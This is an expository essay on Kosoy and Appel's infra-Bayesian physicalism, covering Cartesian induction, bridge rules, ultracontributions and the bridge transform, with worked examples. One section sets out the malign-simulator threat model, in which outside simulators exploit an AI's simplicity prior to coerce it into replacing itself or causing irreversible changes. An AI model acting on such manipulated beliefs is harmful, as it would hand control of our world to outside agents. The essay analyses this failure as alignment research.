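# Infra-Bayesian Physicalism as a Theory of Naturalized Induction

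## Why an agent inside the world needs a different theory of induction

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn about a universe that contains the agent itself. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, and Alexander Appel published it in November 2021. In this theory, an agent holds joint beliefs about the physical world and the outputs of programs, and infers from them which programs the world runs. The agent's own source code is one of those programs, and the agent locates itself in the universe by working out which inputs the world runs that code on. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which restates and revises the theory, presents it as a formal version of computationalist metaphysics, the view that whether something exists depends on whether the universe runs a particular computation, anywhere and in any way.

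*Naturalized induction* means learning about the world by an agent that counts itself as part of that world, and the problem is older than infra-Bayesian physicalism. In an April 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy said that, as far as she knew, the name came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, used it for the project of replacing theories of induction that treat the reasoner as separate from the world. Bensinger's wiki entry *Naturalized Induction* gives a demanding definition, under which the reasoner should treat itself, its data and its own hypotheses as reducible to whatever physics it posits.

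Kosoy has since renamed the framework Formal Computational Realism. Kosoy came to find the term "Infra-Bayesian" confusing, and the framework can even be taken for a rejection of physicalism, because it gives a physical theory no meaning until the theory is combined with beliefs about computable mathematics. An alignment protocol that Kosoy built on the framework was first called PreDCA, then Physicalist Superimitation in Kosoy's 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, and is now called Computational Superimitation. Most writing on the framework still uses its original name.

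### The Cartesian model

Theorists usually model a learning agent as separate from its environment, connected to it only by actions and observations. At each step until a time horizon N, the agent sends an action from a finite set A, and the environment returns an observation from a finite set O. A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and a *destiny* is a history that reaches the horizon. A *policy* π gives an action for every history. A loss function L assigns a number to every destiny, and the agent wants the policy with the least expected loss. (Many authors instead maximize rewards, which is equivalent with the sign reversed.) The environment is then just a rule for the probability of the next observation, given the history and the agent's latest action.

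This is the Cartesian model, named after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating the player. Nothing in the game can overwrite the player's policy. The model also cannot represent the agent's construction, its destruction, or a change to its code, as Kosoy pointed out to Filan.

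A Cartesian agent that starts out ignorant needs a prior, a first assignment of probabilities to hypotheses. Ray Solomonoff's proposal, from the 1960s, takes every computer program as a hypothesis and weights it by its length. If U is a universal computer and l(p) is the length of the program p in bits, a string of data x gets the prior probability

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over the programs p whose output on U begins with x,

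so that each extra bit halves a program's weight. The usual defence of this simplicity prior is Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler explanation, though Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, counts a foundation for the razor only among the "purported" gains of the approach.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, turns the predictor into an agent. Its hypotheses are programs that read actions and print observations and rewards. It weights them by the same 2^(−l(p)), updates by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and plans to maximize expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to sum over all programs. AIXI is an ideal of what an agent would do with unlimited computation, so it is a good place to look for faults that more computation would not fix.

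### Bridge rules

The correct laws of physics would not be enough for such an agent to predict its observations. The laws describe quantum fields, particles, or whatever the fundamental quantities turn out to be, while the agent's hypotheses have to predict the values of pixels on its camera. The agent therefore also needs *bridge rules*, which locate its body in the universe, translate the physical states there into observations, and translate its motor commands into physical events. Kosoy gave Filan the example of predicting what a person will see after turning their head two degrees. Quantum field theory may be simple and elegant, but Kosoy described getting from it to that prediction as "something monstrous".

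The simplicity prior penalizes a hypothesis for its whole length, so if the laws take k bits and the bridge rules take b bits, the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−(k+b)) rather than 2^(−k). Kosoy and Appel think b is likely to exceed k. They grant that b is small compared with the number of bits needed to specify the state of the universe, but learning the state seems to them to raise no special puzzle once the agent knows the laws and the bridge rules.

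They object partly on principle. People adopt a simplicity prior because they expect the world to follow simple laws, but the Cartesian framework applies it to laws and bridge rules together, a combination that nobody expected to be simple. The bridge rule also takes about the same b bits whether it singles out a robot's camera or a clump of dust in outer space whose states it reads as observations, so a Cartesian agent starts out believing it is no more likely to be a robot than a clump of dust. Kosoy and Appel's agent instead starts with knowledge of its own source code and searches an impartial description of the world for that code. Wyeth and Hutter, who would rather modify AIXI directly, class this approach among the more extreme departures from it.

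### The towel and the theory of evolution

Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, so that every pixel goes black. The ordinary hypothesis is that physics carries on as before, and a rival hypothesis is that the fine-structure constant (the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) changes when all the pixels are black. A physicist would discard the rival at once. Describing the event in physical terms would require picking out this camera from all the matter in the universe, and a law of nature that mentioned it would be absurdly contrived.

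The Cartesian agent has no such ground for discarding it. Its hypotheses are already about pixels, and "all pixels black" takes few bits to write down. If ten bits suffice for the whole exception, the rival starts with 1/1024 of the ordinary hypothesis's weight, and no amount of experience before the towel lowers that fraction, because the two hypotheses agree about everything up to then. Filan remarked that the new constant might even be a simpler number than the old one, in which case the exception would need even fewer bits. The towel can refute this rival, but there is another for "all pixels red" and for every other simple pattern the agent has not yet seen. The agent therefore has some reason to think that looking at a blank sheet of coloured card would test whether the constants of nature change.

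Kosoy and Appel attribute this problem to the privileged place that Cartesian reasoning gives the observer. A physicalist agent, in the words of *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, "does not regard itself as inherently special". Their next example has the same cause. People count the theory of evolution's explanation of how people came to exist as evidence for the theory, and they then use the theory to make predictions, such as that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. In Bayesian terms, an agent's existence supports a theory if it is more probable under that theory than under its rivals. For a Cartesian agent, every hypothesis it can frame is already a rule for what the agent observes, so its existence has probability 1 under every theory and can't support any of them.

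Kosoy went further when speaking with Filan, and said that questions about what came before the agent are undefined in the Cartesian framework. That seems too strong, because a program that simulates physics from the Big Bang onwards and then reads off some pixels does contain a past, and an agent with that hypothesis can learn about evolution from fossils. However, the agent cannot count its own existence as additional evidence.

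### Simulators with simpler bridge rules

Kosoy credits the strangest of the failures to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and to a later elaboration by Mark Xu. In this scenario, the inhabitants of another universe, with laws somewhat simpler than ours, want power over our world and know that someone here is building a very capable AI. They simulate what that AI observes and write the results into whatever physical quantities are easiest to specify in their universe, their counterpart of electron spins. The AI now has two hypotheses that fit its data equally well. It may be in our universe, which requires long bridge rules to get from quantum fields to camera pixels, or its observations may be the contents of those spins, which requires only short ones. The simulated Earth need not make the second hypothesis longer, because the simulators and their project follow from the laws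 of their own universe. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter in total, its prior probability is 2^100 (about 10^30) times higher, and the AI becomes practically certain that it lives in a simulation.

The error is harmless while both hypotheses yield the same predictions, but the simulators can choose when the predictions diverge. They can arrange their simulation so that something wonderful follows if the AI replaces itself with an AI of their design, and something horrible follows if it does not. The AI replaces itself, and nothing wonderful happens. This refutes the simulation hypothesis, but the AI that could have learned from the refutation is gone. Filan mentioned a variant in which the threat is so terrible that the AI never disobeys, and so never finds out that the threat was empty. Kosoy thinks that restricting the AI to forecasts would not help, because the simulators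 could choose forecasts that cause irreversible changes in our world to their benefit.

Kosoy admits that the argument sounds absurd at first, but reports finding it more convincing with further thought. It rests on many assumptions about who lives in simple universes and how much they can know about ours. It is still hard to dismiss as a criticism of the simplicity prior as an ideal, because it requires only that a certain program be shorter than another. It is much less clear whether any machine that people could build would weigh hypotheses in a way that makes it vulnerable to the attack. Kosoy also draws a lesson that does not depend on the details: the AI and its makers have the same evidence, seen from different places, but only the AI concludes that the world is a simulation.

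### Whether the extra length matters

A defender of Solomonoff induction can answer that bridge rules add little to a program's length. It might take a few thousand bits to pick out one computer in the universe and say how to read its camera, and the predictor quickly makes up for the extra length. Suppose the predictor always guesses the more probable next bit, and a program of k bits generates the true data x. Each wrong guess means that the true bit had a probability of at most ½, so after m mistakes ξ(x) ≤ 2^(−m). But the true program contributes 2^(−k) to the sum, so ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−k). Hence m ≤ k. A thousand bits of bridge rules therefore raise the limit on total mistakes by a thousand, which is very few compared with the number of bits an agent receives from a video camera.

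Kosoy and Appel reply, first, that practical algorithms may do much worse than this as descriptions lengthen. They cite Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy's analysis of Thompson sampling, a method that draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. An agent's *regret* is its loss beyond that of the best policy it could have followed. Kosoy and Appel say that the time needed for a given guarantee on regret grows as the square of the entropy, a measure of the agent's initial uncertainty. This is doubtful, because the usual bound on regret over T steps is √(½·|A|·H·T), where |A| is the number of actions and H is the entropy of the best action. Under that bound, the time needed to reach a given average regret grows only in proportion to H.

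In their password game, an agent has to enter a password of n binary digits. It earns a reward only for the right password and can try again after a wrong one. The password takes only n bits to describe, but each failure rules out just one of the 2^n candidates, so the time to learn it grows as 2^n. With n = 20, the agent needs about half a million tries on average, whereas a predictor that saw each digit after guessing it could make at most 20 mistakes.

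The two cases differ in feedback. Bridge rules seem more like the digits that the predictor gets to see, because a camera constantly supplies evidence about them. The password game therefore shows that a longer description can be ruinous for an agent, but not that the length of bridge rules is ruinous. Kosoy and Appel also had no proof, when they published the framework, that a physicalist agent would learn any faster.

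The argument is stronger when it is about the harm from mistakes rather than their number. A limit of k mistakes does not protect an agent if one of them is the irreversible act that a simulator was waiting for. Once the data have ruled out the hypotheses that plainly fail, the survivors agree almost everywhere, and evidence that would separate them may come slowly. If one survivor is a malign program 500 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, it starts with 2^500 times as much weight. A cautious agent could decline to predict wherever the surviving hypotheses disagree, as in "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. But to be sure of keeping the true hypothesis, it would have to keep every hypothesis with at least 2^(−500) of the leader's weight, and so many hypotheses would seldom all agree on a prediction.

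The Cartesian agent AIXI cannot discover physicalism for itself, even though Solomonoff's prior covers every computable hypothesis. A physicalist hypothesis has to refer to the agent's source code, and AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no source code of finite length. Kosoy conceded to Filan that a Cartesian agent with access to a computer might discover physicalism, provided that the computer could run some short version of the agent's code. Even then, Kosoy argued, working out what the agent would come to believe would require the physicalist theory.

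### A world larger than the agent

AIXI is the best Bayesian agent for environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, but AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains another AIXI, the true environment is not among the first one's hypotheses. An agent that is part of the universe is always in a similar position, because it cannot hold a complete description of something larger than itself, and the usual Bayesian guarantees no longer hold when the truth lies outside the prior. Kosoy and Appel had been working on this problem before 2021 under the name of infra-Bayesianism. They took from that work the idea that a single hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, which can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open.

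## Beliefs that cover physics and computations together

### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and an agent has no reason to think any value in that range more likely than another. This is *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risks that people can quantify. A Bayesian agent would still settle on one number, perhaps the midpoint of 0.45. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the whole range and calculates expected loss using whichever value in it makes that loss highest. If the loss is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the worst case is a 0.6 chance of heads, and the expected loss is 0.6. If the loss is instead 1 for tails and 0 for heads, the worst case is a 0.3 chance of heads, and the expected loss is 0.7.

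The two values add up to 1.3, which no single probability of heads could produce. If the agent must choose between losing 1 on heads, losing 1 on tails, and losing 0.55 for certain, it takes the certain loss. A Bayesian would do so only if it gave heads and tails each a probability of at least 0.55, which is impossible.

Kosoy and Appel build their sets from measures that may add up to less than 1. A *contribution* on a finite set X is a function θ that gives each x in X a number θ(x) ≥ 0, with Σθ(x) ≤ 1. A probability distribution is a contribution whose total is exactly 1. The expected value of a loss f under θ is θ(f) = Σθ(x)f(x), so any missing mass adds no loss. An *ultracontribution* Θ is a non-empty set of contributions that is closed (it contains its own limits), convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and downward closed (if it contains θ, it contains every contribution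 that is nowhere larger than θ). Its expected loss is

Θ(f) = max θ(f), taken over the contributions θ in Θ.

For the coin, a contribution is a pair (h, t) of masses on heads and tails. The set contains (0.3, 0.7), (0.6, 0.4), all mixtures of these two, and everything smaller, such as (0.2, 0.5). The largest h in it is 0.6, as before. The smaller members don't change this maximum, because shrinking a contribution can't raise the expectation of a nonnegative loss. The mixtures don't change it either, because the expected loss of a mixture lies between those of the contributions being mixed.

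The missing mass is useful when the agent supposes that something is true. Kosoy explained to Filan that, to suppose a program outputs 0, the agent keeps only the contributions that put no mass on the program's other outputs. To suppose that the coin lands tails, it would keep only those with h = 0. No probability distribution in the range has h = 0, so if the agent had only a set of distributions, it would have nothing left. With the ultracontribution, it keeps every (0, t) with t up to 0.7, the highest probability the original belief allowed for tails.

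Sets of probabilities are much older than infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) traces them to Isaac Levi's work on belief states and Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability, where a closed, convex set of distributions is called a *credal set*. The paper adds that infra-Bayesianism is more than an application of credal sets, because its basic objects pair a measure with a constant offset. This offset is the missing mass in different notation. If reward is 1 minus loss, a contribution of total mass 0.7 gives the agent a guaranteed 0.3 of reward.

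### Computational universes and physical states

A physicalist agent's uncertainty is partly about mathematics. Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite alphabet of possible outputs. A *computational universe* y is a function from R to Σ that assigns an output y(r) to every program r, and Γ is the set of all such functions. Three programs that each output 0 or 1 give 2^3 = 8 computational universes, and a hundred such programs give 2^100. If a program has a long output, such as a many-digit number, one can replace it with several programs that each output one digit.

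Nearly all of these universes are wrong about something. Γ even contains assignments on which the program for 7 × 9 and the program for 9 × 7 have different outputs, though a hypothesis can exclude them. (A program that never halts also gets an output in every y, which does no harm because no evidence could ever bear on it.)

R can contain very different kinds of programs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives examples that include programs for computing whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, what colour a given square has after a million steps of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule), and how a person's brain, described neuron by neuron, would respond to a given sensory input. The agent's own code, run on a given history, is another such program, so a belief about Γ is also a belief about what the agent would do.

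The physical side is a finite set Φ of physical states. Each element x of Φ describes the universe across all of space and time, so the word "state" is slightly misleading. If the universe were a grid of N by N cells, each on or off at each of T steps, Φ could be the set of all 2^(T·N²) possible histories of the grid, including those that break its rule for how cells change.

A *physicalist hypothesis* consists of a set Φ and a joint belief Θ, which is an ultracontribution on the set Γ×Φ of pairs (y, x). Kosoy and Appel require at least one member of Θ to have a total mass of 1, so that the hypothesis does not start with anything already assumed. Θ contains claims about how the physical world and the outputs of programs are related, which the Cartesian agent had no way to represent.

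### A pocket calculator

Kosoy gave Filan the example of a person who doesn't know what a program will output but knows that the computer running it will show that output on its screen. For a smaller example, suppose an agent is using a pocket calculator to multiply 47 by 83 and has narrowed the product down to 3,901 or 3,911. R contains only the program that multiplies these numbers, so Γ has two elements. Φ also has two elements, one for each number that the display might show.

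Each of the four pairs lists the product first. If the calculator works, only (3,901, 3,901) and (3,911, 3,911) are possible, and the hypothesis is the set of all contributions on those two pairs. If the display is stuck at 3,901, the possible pairs are (3,901, 3,901) and (3,911, 3,901), and the hypothesis is the set of all contributions on those.

Both hypotheses leave the product completely open, so they give the same expected value for any loss that depends only on the product. A loss of 1 if the product is 3,901 has an expected value of 1 under either hypothesis, and so does a loss of 1 if the product is 3,911. A loss of 1 if the display differs from the product has an expected value of 0 for the working calculator. For the stuck one the value is 1, because in the worst case the product is 3,911. For a calculator that errs one time in ten, whatever the product, it would be 0.1.

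Kosoy and Appel call physics and computations that are correlated in this way "entangled", a term unrelated to entanglement in quantum mechanics. When the calculator works, the physical world would look different if the product were different. The bridge transform uses such differences to determine which programs the world runs.

Filan asked how much work it takes to specify such correlations, and whether someone has to list which physical situations count as which programs. Kosoy's answer was that nobody lists them. The agent starts with a prior that covers many possible correlations, including none at all, and relies on its evidence to narrow them down. (Strictly speaking, it never updates the prior. It chooses one policy in advance, and the hypotheses that matter to its choice of action after some observation are those that fit that observation.)

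A hypothesis still has to correlate programs with physics, and describing that correlation could take many bits, so the theory may still need something like bridge rules. In some universes, the laws already supply the correlation, so describing it takes no extra bits. For example, if the world is a grid that follows a fixed rule, then what the grid does from a given start is both a physical fact and the output of a program in R. It is harder to tell whether the same is true of a robot's source code and the currents in its chips.

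### Hypotheses with different physics

The agent does not know in advance what the world is made of. One hypothesis may describe it as particles moving through space and another as quantum fields, and no single list of states would suit both unless a designer had already settled the physics. Kosoy and Appel therefore give each hypothesis Θᵢ its own set of states Φᵢ, and the hypotheses share only Γ.

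A prior gives each hypothesis Θᵢ a weight ζ(i), with the weights adding up to 1. For a loss f that depends only on y, the agent's expected loss is Σζ(i)Θᵢ(f), the weighted average of the worst-case expected losses under each hypothesis. This makes the agent far less pessimistic than its decision rule suggests. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.99 to a hypothesis that limits the chance of a disaster to 0.01, and a weight of 0.01 to a hypothesis that puts no limit on that chance. If the disaster has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.02.

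Kosoy and Appel have the agent work out separately for each hypothesis which programs the world runs, then drop the physical states and average what remains. Averaging earlier can lose information. Suppose one hypothesis describes the working calculator and another describes a calculator that always displays the wrong candidate. Under either hypothesis, someone who knew which calculator it was could work out the product from the display. But if the agent pooled the two hypotheses over a single Φ, with a weight of ½ each, the result would allow the product to be 3,901 or 3,911, and in both cases the display would be equally likely to show either number. The display would then carry no information about the product. Kosoy and Appel proved that labelling every physical state with its hypothesis before pooling gives the same result as working through the hypotheses separately.

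The weights should favour simple hypotheses, since Occam's razor was the reason for wanting physical hypotheses. Kosoy conceded to Filan that the 2021 paper did not define such a prior, but thought one would not be hard to construct. One could replace the programs in Solomonoff's construction with oracle machines, which are programs that can consult an outside source of answers. The agent would have Knightian uncertainty about those answers. Without an explicit prior, however, Kosoy and Appel could not count the bits that a physicalist hypothesis saves.

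### Why a single probability distribution will not do

A reader of the 2021 paper asked whether a single probability distribution could replace the set. Kosoy replied that it could not, and gave the example of asking whether the universe is running "2+2". If an agent is certain that the output is 4, the answer is always yes, so the question is meaningful only if the agent treats the output as open and asks whether the world would look different if the output were something else. Bayesian uncertainty is not enough, because assigning probability ½ to each output is still a definite claim that leaves the agent no room to vary the output. According to Kosoy, the bridge transform of a single distribution implies that more or less every program is always running.

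The hypothesis must also leave the agent's own future actions open, for a related reason. Suppose it were a single distribution, with a probability of 0.9 that the agent raises its left hand and 0.1 that it raises its right. To evaluate raising the right hand, the agent discards every contribution with any mass on the left. The remaining contributions have a total mass of at most 0.1. The missing mass adds no loss, as if it led to an imaginary outcome without loss, which Kosoy calls "Nirvana". If losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss of raising the right hand is therefore at most 0.1, however terrible the consequences, while for the left hand it could be as high as 0.9. This would bias the agent toward the actions it considered least likely. If the agent instead has Knightian uncertainty about its choice, its hypothesis contains contributions of total mass 1 for each hand, so it can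 compare the two actions by their consequences.

Kosoy's other argument concerns the parts of the world that the agent cannot describe. Kosoy told Filan that a Bayesian who guesses at those parts can fail to learn the rest, even when the rest is perfectly regular. For example, if the even-numbered bits in a sequence follow a pattern and the odd-numbered bits do something outside the agent's prior, the odd bits can prevent the agent from learning the pattern in the even ones.

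Kosoy gave no figures, but the following ones produce this effect. Let each even bit be 1 with probability 0.9 and each odd bit be 1 with probability ⅓. Hypothesis A assigns the correct probability to the even bits but ½ to the odd bits. Hypothesis B assigns the correct probability to the odd bits but 0.8 to the even bits. Compared with the truth, A loses an average of about 0.08 bits of evidence on each odd bit, while B loses about 0.05 on each even bit. After ten thousand bits of each kind, the likelihood ratio typically favors B by a factor of more than 2^200, so a Bayesian who began with both hypotheses is almost certain of the wrong probability for the even bits.

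No prior can fix every such case for an agent that is smaller than its world, although a larger prior would fix this example by including a hypothesis that is right about both the even and odd bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify that the even bits are 1 with probability 0.9 and leave the odd bits open. It is then a set of distributions that includes the true one, so the agent's true expected loss cannot exceed the worst case it calculated. Kosoy argued that averaging over the set would lose this guarantee, because any average is again a single distribution.

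### Whether the physical states are needed

Another reader doubted that Φ is necessary. The agent's loss function does not depend on Φ, and the agent drops the physical states before it evaluates anything, so the reader asked why the agent couldn't start with beliefs about Γ alone.

Kosoy's answer was that Γ alone is not enough. The loss depends on pairs (y, α), where α represents the *manifest facts* as the set of computational universes that can't be physically distinguished. A belief about y alone can't express the difference between a working calculator and a stuck one. If the working calculator shows 3,901, α contains only the universe in which the product is 3,901. If the display is stuck, nothing physical distinguishes the two products, and α can contain both.

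But an agent could also start with a prior on the pairs (y, α), without including physics. Kosoy first objected that the choice of prior matters, and that the right one is arguably the result of applying the bridge transform to a simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses. On reflection, Kosoy said that a simplicity prior on the pairs themselves might be roughly equivalent, if it included only hypotheses that the transform leaves unchanged. In that case, one could remove Φ from the framework but would still need the transform.

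This seems right as far as description length goes. A belief about pairs can be described by a physical theory plus a fixed-length instruction to apply the transform, so a short theory gives a short description. Conversely, if one treats the manifest facts as the physical states, a belief that the transform leaves unchanged serves as its own physicalist hypothesis. The equivalence ignores the time needed to compute the transform, which could matter a great deal to an agent with limited resources. Kosoy also left open the possibility that Φ might be needed after all to specify the best prior.

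*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* goes some way towards the reader's view. It defines a "computationalist hypothesis" directly on the pairs (y, α) and treats Φ only as a means of producing such hypotheses. But the laws that physicists find simple are about particles and fields, not about which programs are running, so someone writing down a plausible hypothesis of this kind would probably still begin with the physics.

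## The bridge transform, from beliefs to running programs

The bridge transform, written Br, extends a physicalist hypothesis Θ from pairs (y, x) to triples (y, α, x), so that the agent also has beliefs about the manifest facts α.

### Manifest facts

The set α contains computational universes that are physically indistinguishable from one another, so it shrinks as more facts become manifest. The output of every program is manifest if α contains only the true computational universe y, while no fact about any program is manifest if α is all of Γ.

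A program r is *realized*, meaning that the world runs it, if every member of α gives it the same output. Suppose r multiplies 7 by 9 and outputs 63 throughout α. If the output varied across α, nothing physical could depend on it, so nobody could have entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or laid 63 tiles in seven rows of nine. This is broader than the usual notion of running a program, because no machine has to carry out r's steps. A printed multiplication table would be enough, provided it would contain a different number if the product were different.

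In the simplest case, α fixes the outputs of some set of programs R₀ and leaves all the others completely open:

α = {y′ ∈ Γ : y′(r) = y(r) for every r in R₀}.

The programs in R₀ are then realized and the others are not. Many sets do not have this form. Two programs that each output 0 or 1 give a Γ with four elements, 00, 01, 10 and 11. It has 15 non-empty subsets, but only nine correspond to a list of realized programs with their outputs. One of the other six is {00, 11}, where the physical world shows that the outputs are equal but not what they are. Similarly, a mathematician can know that 47 × 83 equals 83 × 47 without computing either product. Kosoy and Appel use "entanglement" for this relation between programs too.

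A program can also be partially realized. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2, and a lamp lights up unless the output is 0. When the lamp is lit, α can be {1, 2}. The program is not fully realized, because its output varies within α, but the lit lamp still rules out 0. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat a list of running programs as an imprecise summary of α.

### The definition

Let 2^Γ be the set of all subsets of Γ, and let elΓ be the set of pairs (y, α) in which y is a member of α. Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.1 is as follows. For finite sets Γ and Φ and an ultracontribution Θ on Γ×Φ, the bridge transform Br(Θ) is the ultracontribution on Γ×2^Γ×Φ that contains a contribution θ if and only if

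- supp θ ⊆ elΓ×Φ (the support condition), and
- for every function s from Γ to Γ, pr_{Γ×Φ} χ_{elΓ×Φ} (s × id_{2^Γ×Φ})_* θ ∈ Θ (the substitution condition).

The support of θ, written supp θ, is the set of triples on which θ puts any mass. The support condition therefore means that the true y always lies in α, though α may also contain other possibilities that the physical world doesn't rule out.

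Read from right to left, the substitution condition starts with any rule s that maps each computational universe to another one or to itself. Applying s moves the mass on each triple (y, α, x) to (s(y), α, x), leaving the manifest facts and the physical state unchanged. Next, χ deletes the mass on any triple whose new computational universe is not in α. Then pr drops α and adds up the mass on each pair of a computational universe and a physical state. The result must belong to the original belief Θ for every s.

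One can change y to any other member of α, keeping the physical state x fixed, without leaving the original belief Θ. If some member of α could not occur together with x, then x would distinguish it from y, and it would not belong in α. Moving mass around within α can therefore disqualify θ. Mass moved out of α is deleted, which never disqualifies θ because Θ contains every contribution smaller than one of its members.

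If θ puts a mass of 1 on a single triple (y, α, x), it passes exactly when Θ contains the point mass on (y′, x) for every y′ in α. In the earlier example of a calculator multiplying 47 by 83, if the display is stuck at 3,901, either candidate product can occur with it, so the set {3,901, 3,911} passes and the program may be unrealized. If the calculator works and shows 3,901, the same set fails, because replacing the true product with 3,911 would give a working calculator that shows the wrong number, which the hypothesis excludes. Only {3,901} passes in this case, so the world runs the program.

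For contributions that spread their mass over several triples, it helps to have the condition in terms of expected values. The companion proofs, *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i*, restate it as an inequality. A contribution θ meets the substitution condition if and only if, for every function s from Γ to Γ and every function g from Γ×Φ to the interval [0, 1],

θ(χ[s(y) ∈ α] · g(s(y), x)) ≤ Θ(g),

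where χ[s(y) ∈ α] is 1 if s(y) lies in α and 0 if it does not. The restatement works because a contribution belongs to an ultracontribution exactly when no such function has a higher expected value under the contribution than it has in the worst case over the whole set.

### A program with a faint physical trace

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world ends up in state a or state b. If the output is 0, the chances of a and b are 0.7 and 0.3. If the output is 1, they are 0.4 and 0.6. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, so Θ contains a distribution for each output, all mixtures of the two, and everything smaller. (Kosoy and Appel solved this case for any two distributions, and these numbers are only an illustration.)

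The program is unrealized when α = {0, 1}. To find how much mass a member of Br(Θ) can put there, let m_a and m_b be its mass on α = {0, 1} with states a and b. Let s replace both outputs with 1. All of m_a and m_b then ends up on output 1, because 1 is a member of {0, 1}. A member of Θ can put at most 0.4 on output 1 with state a and at most 0.6 with state b, so m_a ≤ 0.4 and m_b ≤ 0.6. If s replaces both outputs with 0 instead, the same reasoning gives m_a ≤ 0.7 and m_b ≤ 0.3.

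At each point, the mass on "unrealized" can't exceed the mass that either distribution assigns, so m_a is at most 0.4 and m_b is at most 0.3, for a total of at most 0.7.

Some member of Br(Θ) does reach this limit. It puts all its mass on output 0:

| Output y | Manifest facts α | State x | Mass | What remains if s replaces 0 with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1} | a | 0.4 | 0.4 on (1, a) |
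| 0 | {0, 1} | b | 0.3 | 0.3 on (1, b) |
| 0 | {0} | a | 0.3 | nothing, because 1 is not in α |

Only the effect of s on output 0 matters here, so there are two cases. If s keeps 0 unchanged, forgetting α gives 0.7 on a and 0.3 on b, which is the original distribution for output 0. If s replaces 0 with 1, the remaining mass is 0.4 on a and 0.3 on b, which does not exceed the distribution for output 1 at either a or b. Both results belong to Θ.

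The highest probability that the program is unrealized is therefore exactly 0.7. The other 0.3 is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Here the event is state a, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.6 is the general result. If φ(0) and φ(1) are the distributions over physical states for the two outputs, and U is the event that the program is unrealized, then

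Br(Θ)(χ_U) = 1 − d_TV(φ(0), φ(1)).

This number can be read as a minimum probability of running the program. Suppose a machine runs the program with probability 0.3 and then goes to a if the output is 0 and to b if it is 1. With probability 0.7, it does not run the program, and picks a with probability 4/7 and b with probability 3/7. If the output is 0, the machine ends up in a with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.7. If the output is 1, only the random choice can lead to a, so the probability is 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4. Both figures match the hypothesis. By Proposition 2.5, no machine of this kind could produce the two distributions if it ran the program with a probability below 0.3.

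It could run the program more often, though. A machine that always runs the program, and then goes to a with probability 0.7 or 0.4 depending on the output, fits the hypothesis equally well. The size of the overlap between the distributions determines only the lowest probability of the universe running the program that is compatible with the hypothesis, although Kosoy told Filan that it determines the probability itself.

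### From no trace to a perfect record

If both outputs lead to the same distribution over physical states, the total variation distance is 0. In the example, if the chances of a and b were 0.7 and 0.3 whatever the output, the mass on "unrealized" could be as high as 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The stuck display is such a case. In describing it to Filan, Kosoy said that if the universe looks the same either way, it is not running the program, "or at least you cannot be sure" that it is.

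At the other extreme, suppose output 0 always leads to a and output 1 always leads to b, as with the working calculator. The two distributions don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1 and the program certainly runs.

A calculator that shows the wrong candidate one time in ten falls in between. It shows the two candidates with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 for one product, and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other, so the overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The calculator could therefore be failing to multiply a fifth of the time, twice as often as it errs. If it ignored the product in those cases and showed one of the two candidates at random, it would still be right by luck in half of them.

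The total variation distance grows as the physical world contains more evidence of the output. For instance, if the physical state consisted of ten independent readings, each either a or b, with the same probabilities as in the earlier example, the distance would rise from 0.3 to about 0.68.

### When the output is already certain

Now suppose the agent is certain that the program outputs 0 and assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to states a and b. Θ then contains only this distribution and everything smaller, so no member of Θ puts any mass on output 1. As before, let s replace both outputs with 1. This would move any mass on α = {0, 1} to output 1, which Θ doesn't allow. Hence m_a and m_b are both 0, and the program counts as realized.

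This argument does not depend on the probabilities of a and b, so the program counts as realized whatever the physical world is like, even if nothing in it has any connection with the program. This is the formal reason for Kosoy's remark about "2+2". The result is awkward if one expects the transform to detect computation from physics alone, because what counts as running also depends on which outputs the hypothesis leaves open.

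Replacing certainty with ordinary probability does not help much. Suppose the agent gives each output a probability of ½, and there is only one physical state, so nothing physical can depend on the output. A contribution in Br(Θ) with a total mass of 1 must put ½ on each output, since forgetting α must give a member of Θ. Let s replace 0 with 1 and leave 1 unchanged. Output 1 keeps its mass of ½, so moving any mass there from output 0 would bring its total above ½, and the result would not belong to Θ. The contribution therefore has no mass on output 0 with α = {0, 1}. The same argument with the outputs exchanged excludes mass on output 1 with α = {0, 1}, so the program is certainly realized.

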